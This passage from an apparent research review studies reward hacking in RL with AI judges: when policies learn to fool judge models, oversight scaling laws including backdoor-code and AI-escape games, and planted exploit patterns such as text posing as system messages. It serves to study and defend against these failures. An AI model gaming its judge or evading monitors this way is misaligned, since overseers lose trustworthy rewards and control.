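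The choice of which answers to label also matters. In Reddy and Karmakar's programming tests, labelling the answers the judge ranked highest was about ten times as efficient as labelling random ones. They also trained a policy with GRPO against a fixed reward model, and its true reward, measured by running its programs, fell by 90%. When they kept refitting the reward model on a 10% stream of true-outcome labels, the policy ended with six times as much true reward as in the fixed run. Labels collected during training can reveal errors that the policy is currently exploiting and that an initial set of M comparisons may not cover.

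### How much one bit can unlock

In some simple cases, one more bit of information allows at most one more bit of optimization. Suppose an outcome is 0 if an agent's choice matches a hidden coin and 1 if it doesn't. An agent that can't see the coin has no influence over the odds, but one that sees it can always produce the outcome it wants. One bit of observation therefore provides one bit of control, where control means how much an onlooker could learn about the agent's goal from the outcome.

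The rule can fail when an agent observes a password, because 50 bits of observation can then provide far more than 50 bits of optimization. Suppose an agent can set a million bits of the outcome, but only by entering a random 50-bit password. If it hasn't seen the password, it has about one chance in 10¹⁵ of guessing correctly, so its expected control is about a billionth of a bit. Seeing the password raises that to a million bits.

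Counting the agent's knowledge of how the lock works doesn't restore a fixed exchange rate, even if the lock is responsible for most of the agent's gain. A full description of the mechanism could take more bits than the agent gains, but a regular mechanism has a short description.

Judge training is usually at the opposite extreme. By the log M rule, 300,000 comparisons contain up to 300,000 bits, or about 208,000 nats, but support only 12.6 nats of pressure per prompt. The totals aren't directly comparable, because the same comparisons help the judge with every prompt. Still, each nat of comparison data supports very little pressure, partly because the model assumes that rewards are independent, so the judge learns nothing from a comparison about answers outside the pair. Real judges can learn more general facts. For example, it takes few bits to specify that a certain opening phrase carries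 no evidence, but a judge that learns this could block an exploit that would otherwise come to dominate the policy's answers.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider the most extreme pressure, an agent that knows its environment and fully maximizes a proxy reward. They ask how much information the proxy must contain about the true reward for the result to be acceptable. In their model, the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, and any particular outcome may be impossible to reach. If a is the highest chance that any given outcome is reachable, the required information is at least

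(1/a)·[v log(v/u) + (1 − v) log((1 − v)/(1 − u))].

Here v is the lowest acceptable average reward, and u is a benchmark for what the agent would achieve by maximizing an unrelated reward function. With v = 0.5 and u = 0.01, the bracket is 1.6 nats, or 2.3 bits. If each outcome has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being reachable, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. The requirement is so large because any single good outcome is probably out of reach, so the proxy has to rank many alternatives correctly.

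The bound is lower if similar outcomes have similar rewards, because the proxy can then cover a whole group of outcomes at once. Marklund and colleagues still expect the requirement to be impractically large in complex environments. But they also prove that, under a mild condition, for any positive number of bits, however small, there is a proxy that does better than no optimization if the pressure is low enough. They measure pressure by the weight on proxy reward relative to a KL penalty. The theorem doesn't give the value of a beneficial weight or show how fast it can rise as the proxy gains information.

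## Testing size ratios and capability gaps as predictors of onset

The limits derived from information depend on the judge's errors and training data but leave out the policy's skill. Many researchers expect that skill to matter, because a judge that easily catches a weak model's mistakes may miss those of a stronger one. The safe amount of pressure would then depend on how much more capable the judge is than the policy, and a developer could estimate that amount before training. The size ratio, the judge's parameter count divided by the policy's, is the simplest measure of this difference. The capability gap instead compares the two models' measured skill on the task.

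*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* says that reward hacking worsens "precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". In its experiments, the policy exploited the judge sooner when the judge's reasoning was switched off, but this lowered both the judge's own capability and its capability relative to the policy, so either could explain the earlier onset.

### Oversight as a contest between ratings

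Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, turned the idea into a formula. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an attacker, each with an Elo rating for that game. If the ratings are E_O and E_A, the overseer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_A − E_O)/400)).

The overseer's chance of winning depends only on the difference between its rating and the attacker's. It wins half the time against an attacker with the same rating and 9% of the time against one rated 400 points higher.

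Engels and colleagues predict these ratings from a model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between models' answers. Below a certain general rating, a model can't really play the game, and its game rating stays flat. Above that point, the game rating rises in a straight line until the model plays as well as the game allows, then flattens again. The researchers checked this shape on a game in which players take turns adding to a total and the first to reach 21 wins.

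Suppose both players are on the sloping part of their curves, with general ratings g_O and g_A and slopes m_O and m_A. Then

E_O − E_A = c + m_O·g_O − m_A·g_A,

where c is a constant for the game. The gap in general ability, g_O − g_A, determines the outcome only if the two slopes are equal. If the attacker's slope is zero, its ability drops out and only the overseer's matters.

The slopes differed widely across the four oversight games tested. The last column is the overseer's estimated chance of success against an attacker 400 points stronger in general ability.

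| Game | Overseer's task | Overseer's slope | Attacker's slope | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify one secret killer | steeper | less steep | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge chooses between two debaters | rising | near zero | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector spots a hidden fault in a program | nearly flat | steep | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a role-play | rising | near zero | 9.4% |

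These estimates let the overseer work through a chain of intermediate models, each checking a slightly stronger one. Even so, the result for Debate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing.

The model therefore supports a universal gap rule less strongly than its formula suggests. In Debate and Wargames, the outcome depended mainly on the overseer's ability, and in Backdoor Code mainly on the attacker's. Stronger attackers in Backdoor Code were better at writing backdoors that worked, but not at hiding faults. The games also involved no training, so no attacker could learn one overseer's weaknesses over thousands of attempts. Engels and colleagues list reinforcement learning from human feedback among the settings still to be tested.

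### The judge's own errors

The rival explanation is that the judge's errors determine how exploitation develops, whatever the policy's relative strength. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a simple version for GRPO with a judge that accepts or rejects. Let J be the share of correct answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If p is the probability that the policy answers a prompt wrongly, then

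dp/dt = −η·(J/σ)·p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. A judge that accepts 80% of correct answers and 45% of wrong ones has J = 0.35, and training gradually eliminates wrong answers. If those two percentages were reversed, wrong answers would take over. The policy's initial skill enters only through p, which affects the speed of the change but not its direction.

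Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs and added artificial errors to the reward. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the prediction on naturally occurring errors, using tests that let some faulty programs pass but still had a J well above zero. On average, wrong but accepted programs didn't become more common in any of the three families studied. But close to half of the mistaken reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on tasks that a developer could have identified in advance.

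The formula describes the direction of training at one moment, but Rad and colleagues note that both acceptance rates may drift as training continues. Exploitation is one such drift, in which the policy moves toward the wrong answers that the judge accepts most readily. J can therefore start positive and shrink toward zero, and predicting when requires a forecast of both rates, which the formula doesn't provide.

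### Why the comparison has to be crossed

Most experiments can't distinguish the two explanations. A larger judge makes fewer errors but also has a wider lead over the policy, so both explanations predict a later onset. Changing only the policy is more informative, and two earlier results of this kind don't support the gap explanation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the policy's size hardly moved the peak of gold reward, and in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, policies of three sizes exploited a weak judge to a similar degree. But policies of different sizes may also differ in their starting errors and in how quickly they learn.

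A crossed design compares pairings that have similar capability gaps but different judges. The most useful comparison is one where the worse judge has the larger lead over the model it judges. Exploitation should then start later with the worse judge if the gap matters most, but later with the better judge if the judge's errors matter most.

### Twelve pairings on school math

Wang designed an experiment of this kind using GSM8K, and the earlier results for three Qwen2.5 judges come from it. Wang first trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on 2,000 worked solutions, after which they solved 33% and 61% of held-out problems. The smaller policy then trained against seven judges and the larger against five, for 12 pairings and 42 runs. The judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and came from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama and OLMo-2 families.

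The reward was a score between 0 and 1 based on how much more likely the judge was to answer "Yes" than "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct. As before, onset is the step at which the fooled fraction h reaches 0.3.

Wang measures a judge's skill by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The capability gap is

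gap = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy),

where logit(x) = log[x/(1 − x)], and both measurements come from before training. For the smaller policy and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the AUC is 0.844 and the accuracy 0.33, so the gap is 1.69 − (−0.71) = 2.40.

Wang chose two comparisons, each between two policy-judge pairings, before running the experiments that completed them. In the table, "0.5B × Qwen 3B" means the 0.5-billion-parameter policy trained against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge.

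| | Size ratio | Capability gap | Judge's AUC | Onset (step) | Plateau of h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pair 1** | | | | | |
| 0.5B × Qwen 3B | 6.3 | 2.40 | 0.844 | 17 | 0.82 |
| 1.5B × Qwen 7B | 4.9 | 1.49 | 0.873 | 45 | 0.41 |
| **Pair 2** | | | | | |
| 0.5B × Qwen 1.5B | 3.1 | 1.76 | 0.740 | 14 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B × Qwen 3B | 2.0 | 0.99 | 0.808 | 23 | 0.65 |

In both pairs, the judge with the larger lead failed sooner and more completely. Its onset came 2.6 times as early in the first pair (interval roughly 2.0 to 3.2) and 1.6 times as early in the second. The size ratio and the capability gap therefore both predict the wrong order of onset, while the judge's AUC predicts the right one.

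The first pair has the same order when pressure is measured in KL divergence. The smaller policy reached onset at 5.0 to 7.3 nats per answer and the larger one at 13.5 to 15.8 nats, though Wang had these measurements for only two of the four runs with the 7-billion-parameter judge. How far each policy moves per step therefore doesn't fully explain the difference in onset, and no single KL value marks the onset for both pairings.

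Four of the judges trained both policies, which allows a more direct check. Moving from the smaller to the larger policy reduced the capability gap by 1.3 to 1.5 under each of these judges, so onset should have come sooner. It came later with three of them, moving from step 14 to 17 with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, from 17 to 23 with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, and from 19 to 34 with the 3-billion-parameter Llama judge. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, it came slightly sooner, at step 45 instead of 49, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

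The larger policy may solve the easy problems, leaving wrong answers only on harder ones, which could skew the comparison. Wang therefore recalculated h on 324 problems that both policies had always got wrong before training. The results were close to those for all problems. Over the first 50 steps with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, h was 0.49 for the smaller policy and 0.35 for the larger.

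### What the correlations can show

The pairs compare only four of the 12 pairings, while rank correlations use all 12. A useful predictor should correlate positively with onset and negatively with the plateau. Wang reports the correlations for the capability gap and AUC, and those for the two measures of size can be calculated from Wang's published results.

| Predictor | Correlation with onset | Correlation with plateau |
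|---|---|---|
| Size ratio | 0.32 | −0.45 |
| Capability gap | 0.15 | −0.30 |
| Judge's AUC | 0.51 | −0.69 |
| Judge's size alone | about 0.7 | about −0.8 |

Dividing the judge's size by the policy's makes it a worse predictor of both outcomes, and subtracting the policy's accuracy from the judge's AUC makes the AUC a worse predictor too. This favours the view that the judge's own capability matters more than its lead over the policy, at least while the judge is about as large as the policy or larger.

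The evidence is still limited. Of the four correlations Wang reports, only the one between AUC and plateau has a 95% interval that excludes zero (−0.94 to −0.14). For onset, the interval is −0.18 to 0.92 for AUC and −0.52 to 0.72 for the gap. Wang also compared the two predictors directly and found no statistically significant difference between them for either outcome. The 12 pairings share judges and policies, so they aren't fully independent, and the true intervals are wider.

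The definition of the gap makes the comparison even harder. For any given policy, the gap is the judge's logit AUC minus a constant, so it ranks the judges exactly as AUC does. The gap and AUC can rank judges differently only across policies, and there were only two policies.

The formula also subtracts one kind of skill from another, since AUC measures how well a model recognizes correct answers and accuracy measures how well it produces them. A gap of zero therefore doesn't mean that the judge and policy are equally skilled. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge solved 60.5% of the held-out problems, about the same as the larger policy's 61%, yet the formula gives a gap of about 0.3 in the judge's favour. Accuracy couldn't be used to measure skill across the whole set of judges because Wang measured it for only two of them.

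### Judges of the same size

A size ratio can't explain differences between judges of the same size, and those differences were large. The smaller policy trained against three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each about 15 or 16 times its size.

| Judge | AUC | Onset (step) | Plateau of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 49 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 23 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 17 | 0.85 |

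Within each family, the policy fooled the larger judge less thoroughly than the smaller one. But the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 judge did no better than the 3-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama judges, whose plateaus were 0.82 and 0.83. Parameter count therefore roughly predicts how well a judge resists being fooled over a wide range of sizes, but it is a poor basis for choosing between similar models.

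AUC ranks the three judges correctly, but it fails elsewhere. With the larger policy, the 3-billion-parameter Llama judge and the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge had nearly equal AUCs, at 0.697 and 0.702. Yet onset came at step 34 with the Llama judge and at step 18 with the Qwen3 judge, and the plateaus were 0.80 and 0.98, respectively. Judges with similar AUCs on a fixed sample can therefore differ almost twofold in onset step.

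Wang also tested eight candidates for a better predictor than AUC on the first eight pairings. The best was the slope of a curve relating the judge's score to the probability that an answer is correct. Its rank correlation with the plateau was 0.95 in absolute value, compared with 0.76 for AUC. Wang then fixed the predictor and its fitted formula before training the smaller policy against three new judges. For these judges, the slope's average error in predicting the plateau was 0.19, about twice that of AUC, and the two had equal errors for onset. This suggests that fit to a few runs is a poor basis for choosing a predictor. AUC ranked all three new judges correctly, but a random ranking would do so one time in six.

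The exploits give some further support to the view that the particular judge matters. Most were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one, the policy worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then added them up to 31, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer. In a sample of 220 accepted answers that the automatic check had marked wrong, 127 set the problem up incorrectly, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity. Arithmetic slips were no more common with the weaker Qwen judges than with the strongest, so the weaker judges weren't failing simply because they were worse at arithmetic. When Wang showed the exploits to a Llama judge not used in training, those learned against the weakest Qwen judge hardly fooled it, and those learned against the two stronger ones fooled it only partly.

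### How the threshold changes the answer

Wang's original threshold for onset was h = 0.5, just above the strongest judge's plateaus. Lowering it to 0.3 changed several conclusions. The steps in the table are averages from Wang's statistical model, which allows for runs that never crossed the threshold.

| Comparison | Onset at h = 0.5 | Onset at h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger or smaller policy, Qwen 7B judge | 90 or 192, clear difference | 45 or 49, no clear difference |
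| Larger or smaller policy, Qwen 3B judge | 37 or 26, borderline | 23 or 17, clear difference |
| Llama 3B or Qwen 3B judge, smaller policy | 39 or 26, clear difference | 19 or 17, no clear difference |
| Llama 8B or Llama 3B judge, smaller policy | 44 or 39, no clear difference | 23 or 19, clear difference |
| OLMo-2 7B or 1B judge, smaller policy | 25 or 19, no clear difference | 17 or 13, clear difference |

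The first row matters most for the gap explanation. At the higher threshold, the larger policy seems to exploit the 7-billion-parameter judge about twice as fast as the smaller policy does, as that explanation predicts. Wang's rule, written before the runs, also indicated a policy effect under the strong judge. But Wang rejects that reading because the effect disappears at the lower threshold and when pressure is measured in KL.

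Part of the apparent effect came from the answer checker. If the policy had dropped the required format, the checker took the last number in the solution as the answer, so it read a solution ending "240 oysters in 2 hours" as 2. Of 50 answers from the larger policy that the 7-billion-parameter judge had accepted but the checker had marked wrong, 12 were correct. A more lenient checker lowered that pairing's plateau from 0.41 to 0.37 and removed the difference between the two policies.

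Both key pairs kept their order when the threshold changed. In the first, the pairing with the larger gap reached onset 3.5 times as early at h = 0.5 and 2.6 times as early at h = 0.3. In the second, the factors were 1.9 and 1.6.

The definition of h subtracts the judge's false-positive rate before training, which differed between policies. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge initially accepted 27% of the smaller policy's wrong answers and 36% of the larger policy's. If onset were instead the point at which the judge accepts 60% of all wrong answers, the smaller policy would have to reach h = 0.46 and the larger only h = 0.38. An absolute threshold would therefore fit the gap explanation somewhat better when one judge faces two policies. The explanation would still fail for the first pair, where the larger policy would have to reach h = 0.49 against the 7-billion-parameter judge.

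### Stronger policies make errors that are harder to catch

The judge's error rate also depends on which model wrote the answers, so the two explanations overlap. All four judges that Wang paired with both policies had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this dependence much more broadly by having 15 models judge one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge rejected 68% of the wrong math answers written by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but only 17% of those written by a newer 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. *Checking the Checkers* cites these figures, which compare two separate models rather than one model before and after training.

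Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of mistake. Weak models often contradict themselves or make visible slips, while strong ones tend to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult open-ended mathematics, shows the same pattern with three frontier models. All three spotted errors most easily in the answers of the weakest model, Claude Sonnet 4, which couldn't identify errors in the stronger models' answers.

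A more capable judge isn't always more accurate. On problems of medium difficulty, a judge's accuracy rose almost linearly with its ability to solve them, but on hard math problems it levelled off at about 65%. GPT-4o's advantage over a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge also shrank as the models they judged became stronger. If training behaves similarly, a judge may not stay equally reliable when a developer doubles the sizes of both policy and judge.

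These studies used fixed answers, so they measure how many errors a judge misses at the start, not how soon a policy learns to produce more of them. Wang's larger policy started with the advantage but generally didn't reach onset sooner.

The results also help explain why theories with fixed error rates fail to predict onset. Wang set each judge's acceptance threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers before training. At those thresholds, the judges accepted between 16% and 56% of wrong answers, which gives a J between about 0.24 and 0.64. If these error rates stayed fixed, the formula of Rad and colleagues would predict rising accuracy in every pairing. But by steps 101 to 150, the weakest judges were accepting 98% or 99% of wrong answers, so J was at most about 0.02, and the policies' held-out accuracy had fallen. The comparison is loose because Wang's policies trained on a continuous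 score rather than yes-or-no verdicts.

### When the judge is the weaker model

The capability gap may matter more when the policy is more capable than the judge, which is the main concern for researchers who expect weaker models to supervise stronger ones. Wang's experiment has only one judge smaller than its policy, the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. It was 0.39 times the size of the larger policy but solved 58.5% of the held-out problems, nearly as many as the policy's 61%. Onset came at step 18, compared with step 17 for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, although the size ratio was only two-fifths as large. This is evidence against the size ratio as a predictor, but it hardly tests the capability gap because the judge and policy were almost equally capable. The judge also came from a different family than the policy, and its plateau of 0.98 left almost no room for a worse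 result.

Raychev and colleagues tested larger size ratios in creative writing, with policies up to about seven times the judge's size. Some of their results look like a gap effect. Against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, gold reward peaked sooner for larger policies. It peaked around step 130 for the policy twice the judge's size, but only near the end of the run for the policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters.

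An 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 against a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned, but at step 450 against a judge of the same size that didn't. The ratio of judge size to policy size was 0.5 in both cases. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and a 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge, the ratio was 3.5, yet the peak came at a similar point, step 430. The runs with non-reasoning judges ended soon after these peaks, so the true peaks may have come later, but that wouldn't remove the contrast with step 130.

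Swapping the sizes of the policy and judge had no consistent effect either. Raychev and colleagues compared an 8-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter judge with the reverse arrangement, scoring each run by the average gold rating of its five best versions. The larger policy with the smaller judge scored higher when the judges were non-reasoning models (1,645 points against 1,513) but lower when they were reasoning models (1,402 against 1,488). These ratings combine the policy's writing ability with any damage from exploitation, so we can't tell from them which arrangement delayed onset.

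In Wang's experiments, exploitation began without a clear earlier phase of real improvement. No pairing raised average held-out accuracy by more than about 4 percentage points at any evaluation. The larger policy gained 5.4 points when true answers were the reward, so the judges were at least partly responsible for its smaller gains when they supplied the reward. The results therefore describe how quickly a policy finds errors that the judge makes from the start, and they may not apply to runs in which gold reward rises a long way before falling. The experiments also covered only one kind of problem and one training recipe, and all the judges answered without reasoning.

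Deng and colleagues found that the same starting policy reached onset at very different times when they changed the order of the training tasks, the number of rollouts or the learning rate. A size ratio or a gap measured before training is the same in all of these runs, so it could at best rank pairings trained in the same way.

A cleaner test of the capability gap would need a judge from the same family as the policy that is clearly worse at the task but still recognizes most mistakes. Wang tried to include a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, but its AUC on the larger policy's answers was only 0.58, below the preset minimum of 0.60. This judge can barely tell right answers from wrong ones before training begins, so an early onset could reflect its own errors as easily as the policy's greater capability. Pairing a competent judge with a much more capable policy would require larger models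 than Wang trained.

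## Predicting onset from how often exploits are produced and accepted

A capability gap leaves out what the policy actually writes. A serious flaw in the judge does no harm if the policy never triggers it, and neither does a bad answer that the judge always rejects. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the two rates. If the policy writes N rollouts per step, a share r of them consist of a given exploit, and the judge accepts a share f of those, then

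exposure = N · r · f.

Exposure, the product of N, r and f, is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. N and r come from the policy's side, while f, the judge's false-positive rate on the exploit, measures how closely the judge scrutinizes it. The two sides don't need a common unit because they are multiplied.

### A worked example

Suppose a policy writes 256 rollouts per step, 2% of them are a certain exploit, and the judge accepts 60% of those. The exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.60, or about 3.1 rewarded exploits per step. To forecast the onset step t, Lyu and colleagues fitted a line to the first onsets in their main runs:

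log t = 5.64 − 1.03 · log(exposure).

The slope is close to −1, so t is roughly 280 divided by the exposure. The table applies the exact fit.

| Setting | Exposure | Forecast onset |
|---|---|---|
| 256 rollouts, 60% accepted | 3.1 | step 89 |
| 256 rollouts, 30% accepted | 1.5 | step 181 |
| 512 rollouts, 60% accepted | 6.1 | step 43 |
| 512 rollouts, 30% accepted | 3.1 | step 89 |

Halving the false-positive rate roughly doubles the forecast, and doubling the rollouts roughly halves it. The scatter is wide, with the 90% range for the first row running from about step 47 to step 166.

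The last row gives a conversion rate between pressure and scrutiny. A developer who doubles the rollouts per step can keep the same forecast by halving the judge's false-positive rate on the exploit. If pressure is the total number of rollouts and scrutiny is 1/f, the relationship is nearly the simple case P\* = cS, in which exploitation begins at a fixed ratio of pressure to scrutiny. But c depends on how often the starting policy produces the exploit, so it changes with the policy and the exploit.

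The effect of N, the number of rollouts per step, is also untested, because every run in the study used 256. A larger batch contains more exploits but also more rollouts without them, and training usually averages over the batch, so the exploit's share of each update could stay the same and onset might hardly change. Deng and colleagues found that more rollouts per prompt can make onset earlier, which is the direction the formula predicts.

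### Planting exploits at known rates

Lyu and colleagues tested 14 known patterns of worthless answer, such as stray punctuation, an unsupported claim to be correct, or text made to look like a system message. Only 19 of the 174,760 answers sampled from their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, matched any pattern, so exposure would have started below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted every such answer.

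The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these doses across three starting policies so that every pattern had every dose once. This let them vary how often the policy produced a pattern without changing how often a judge accepted it. Before training, they measured production rates on 4,000 sampled answers per set of problems and acceptance rates on 471 problems.

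The 36 main runs used seven judges. Twenty-four runs combined four judges with three starting policies and two sets of problems, one hard and one easy. Nine tested three further judges on the hard set, and three were controls without planted patterns. Exploitation began in 12 runs, and in all 12 it began with the pattern that had the highest exposure.

Two sets of follow-up runs tested predictions recorded in advance. In six runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions. In four others, they repeated a main run with a rule that blocked one pattern. The table shows how many first exploits each measure identified.

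| Runs with exploitation | Exposure | False-positive rate alone | Production rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 main runs | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 runs with two planted patterns | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 runs with one pattern blocked | 3 | 0 | 2 |

In five of the 12 main runs, the first exploit had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest production rate. Exposure was also better than the false-positive rate alone at separating exploited patterns from the rest, though by a smaller margin. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, exposure ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the false-positive rate.

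As a predictor, the judge's overall accuracy scored 37.9% on the same test, which is worse than chance. Accuracy, like AUC, averages over many answers, while a policy needs only one pattern that works. A fine-tuned version of one judge was more accurate than the original (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted two of the patterns on more than 60% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

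The 12 main runs share three starting policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. But each two-pattern run had its own starting policy, and exposure predicted correctly for all nine starting policies across the two sets. The planted doses also differed by a factor of only 13. Natural production rates may vary far more, in which case production might matter more relative to acceptance than it did here.

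### How well exposure predicts timing

Patterns had received between 234 and 804 rewards by onset. If onset takes a roughly fixed number of rewards, the pattern rewarded most often should reach it first, and the onset step should be inversely proportional to exposure. The fitted power of −1.03 is close to the −1 this predicts. The number of rewards isn't quite fixed because rewarded patterns become more common. The first exploits in the main runs received rewards at 1.2 to 2.6 times their starting rate.

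All nine correctly predicted first exploits in the follow-up runs reached onset inside the 90% range that Lyu and colleagues had recorded. But in the two-pattern runs, onset always came early, at 62% to 73% of the forecast step, possibly because the two patterns had less competition than the 14 in the main runs.

The forecast seems to predict onset too early for weak exploits. It puts onset at step 281 for an exposure of 1, but no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 reached onset in the main runs, which lasted 300 steps. Among the hard-problem runs with planted patterns, 12 of the 13 with a pattern at or above 1.92 led to exploitation, and none of the other eight did. The researchers chose this cutoff from the results, which partly explains why it separates the runs so well. In a fairer test on the three further judges, the same cutoff correctly predicted whether exploitation would begin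 in eight of nine runs.

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

Before the planting, the policy solved about 17% of the hard problems and 76% of the easy ones. Exploitation began only on the hard set, although some patterns had exposures as high as 9.4 on the easy set. The judges were no more lenient on hard problems, accepting 14.7% of the worthless answers in each set.

Group normalization in GRPO explains much of the difference, because it gives an accepted answer a larger advantage when the judge accepts fewer of the others in its group. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems, so an accepted exploit had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. They accepted 61% to 67% of answers to easy problems, which reduced the advantage to 0.7 to 0.8. For the same judge, an accepted exploit's advantage was therefore about 2.6 times as large on a hard problem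 as on an easy one.

Removing the division by the standard deviation, as some versions of GRPO do, would narrow the difference but not remove it. An accepted answer would gain about 0.79 on hard problems and 0.36 on easy ones, because its reward would still be compared with the group's average.

Rejected exploits count too. On average, a pattern gains only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. A pattern that the judge accepts half the time gains ground when the group's average is 20% but loses ground when it is 64%. Lyu and colleagues turned this into a second score,

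r(f − q₀) / √[q₀(1 − q₀)],

where q₀ is the share of the starting policy's answers that the judge accepts. It separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did (99.3% against 97.4%), mostly because it gave low scores to the patterns that stayed flat on easy problems.

The second score also changes the worked example. If the judge accepts 22% of all answers, lowering its false-positive rate on the exploit from 60% to 30% halves the exposure but cuts the exploit's average advantage, f − q₀, by almost four-fifths, from 38 points to 8. Better scrutiny may therefore delay onset by more than the drop in exposure implies. One blocked-pattern run is consistent with this. The pattern with the highest remaining exposure had a false-positive rate of 30%, barely above the judge's average of 26%, and it never became common.

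The two sets of problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference. But Deng and colleagues saw a related effect in programming, where training on easy problems first led to earlier onset than many other orders did. They suggest that this order clusters the hard problems late in training, when few correct answers are left to compete with the exploits.

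### After the first exploit

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it doesn't predict which exploit will dominate later. In six of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, a second pattern reached onset, and the judge always accepted it more often than the first. In three of these runs, the second pattern had replaced the first by step 300, even though its exposure before training was only 0.89 to 1.46. Once the first exploit fills most of each group, the group's average approaches that exploit's acceptance rate, so only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can gain. Production rates therefore matter most at the start of a run, before false-positive rates become more important.

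Exploits that spread equally easily can also do different amounts of damage. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models to add and subtract long decimals. The verifier was exact, except that it accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was a polite opening, the models added it to mostly correct working. When the word was associated with computer code, they wrote imitation programs followed by an arbitrary result. According to *Checking the Checkers*, accuracy levelled off at 64.3% in the first case and fell to 0.6% in the second, compared with 85.6% under a fully exact verifier.

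Egashira and colleagues relate the loss of accuracy to how often the starting policy uses the word multiplied by the average advantage of the answers that contain it, a product much like the second score above. A word that led to a false acceptance only half the time was not worth exploiting. A low false-positive rate before training gave no assurance, because a rare trigger barely affects the rate at first but can still lead to complete collapse.

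### Simulating the whole recipe

Deng and colleagues argue that starting rates are not enough to predict onset. In their programming runs, a policy that hacked more often before training sometimes took much longer to reach onset. Onset also varied with the recipe when the starting policy stayed the same.

Their alternative, SimHack, simulates the run. For each training prompt, it keeps the probabilities of three kinds of answer: correct, hacking and other. The starting probabilities come from sampling the policy before training. At each simulated step, the program picks the prompts the recipe calls for, draws answers at random, and calculates each answer's advantage within its group. It then updates the log-odds of correct and hacking answers on every prompt, including those not in the batch. If Δ is the change in log-odds since the start and η the learning rate, the update is, leaving out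 a smoothing term,

Δ ← Δ + η(AΔ + b).

A strengthens or weakens changes that have already happened, and b adds new ones. Both depend on the sampled answers through parameters fitted to a few real runs. They capture how much rewarding hacking on one prompt makes hacking more likely on others.

In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, all using one recipe. They then simulated eight recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model 100 times each and compared the results with real runs. As a benchmark, they also predicted each recipe's onset from five real runs of that recipe.

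| | Simulator | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Loss in predicting the earliest fifth of onsets | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The simulator did better at predicting typical onset and at ranking the recipes, but it was hardly better at predicting when the earliest runs would fail. One recipe, with a lower learning rate, had zero error under both methods, probably because none of its runs reached the threshold and all had the final step recorded as their onset. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

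The method also takes little compute. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with about 49 for a single run of the larger model. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four prompt orders from a set they had designed to delay hacking. In real training, onset came 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four ordinary ones.

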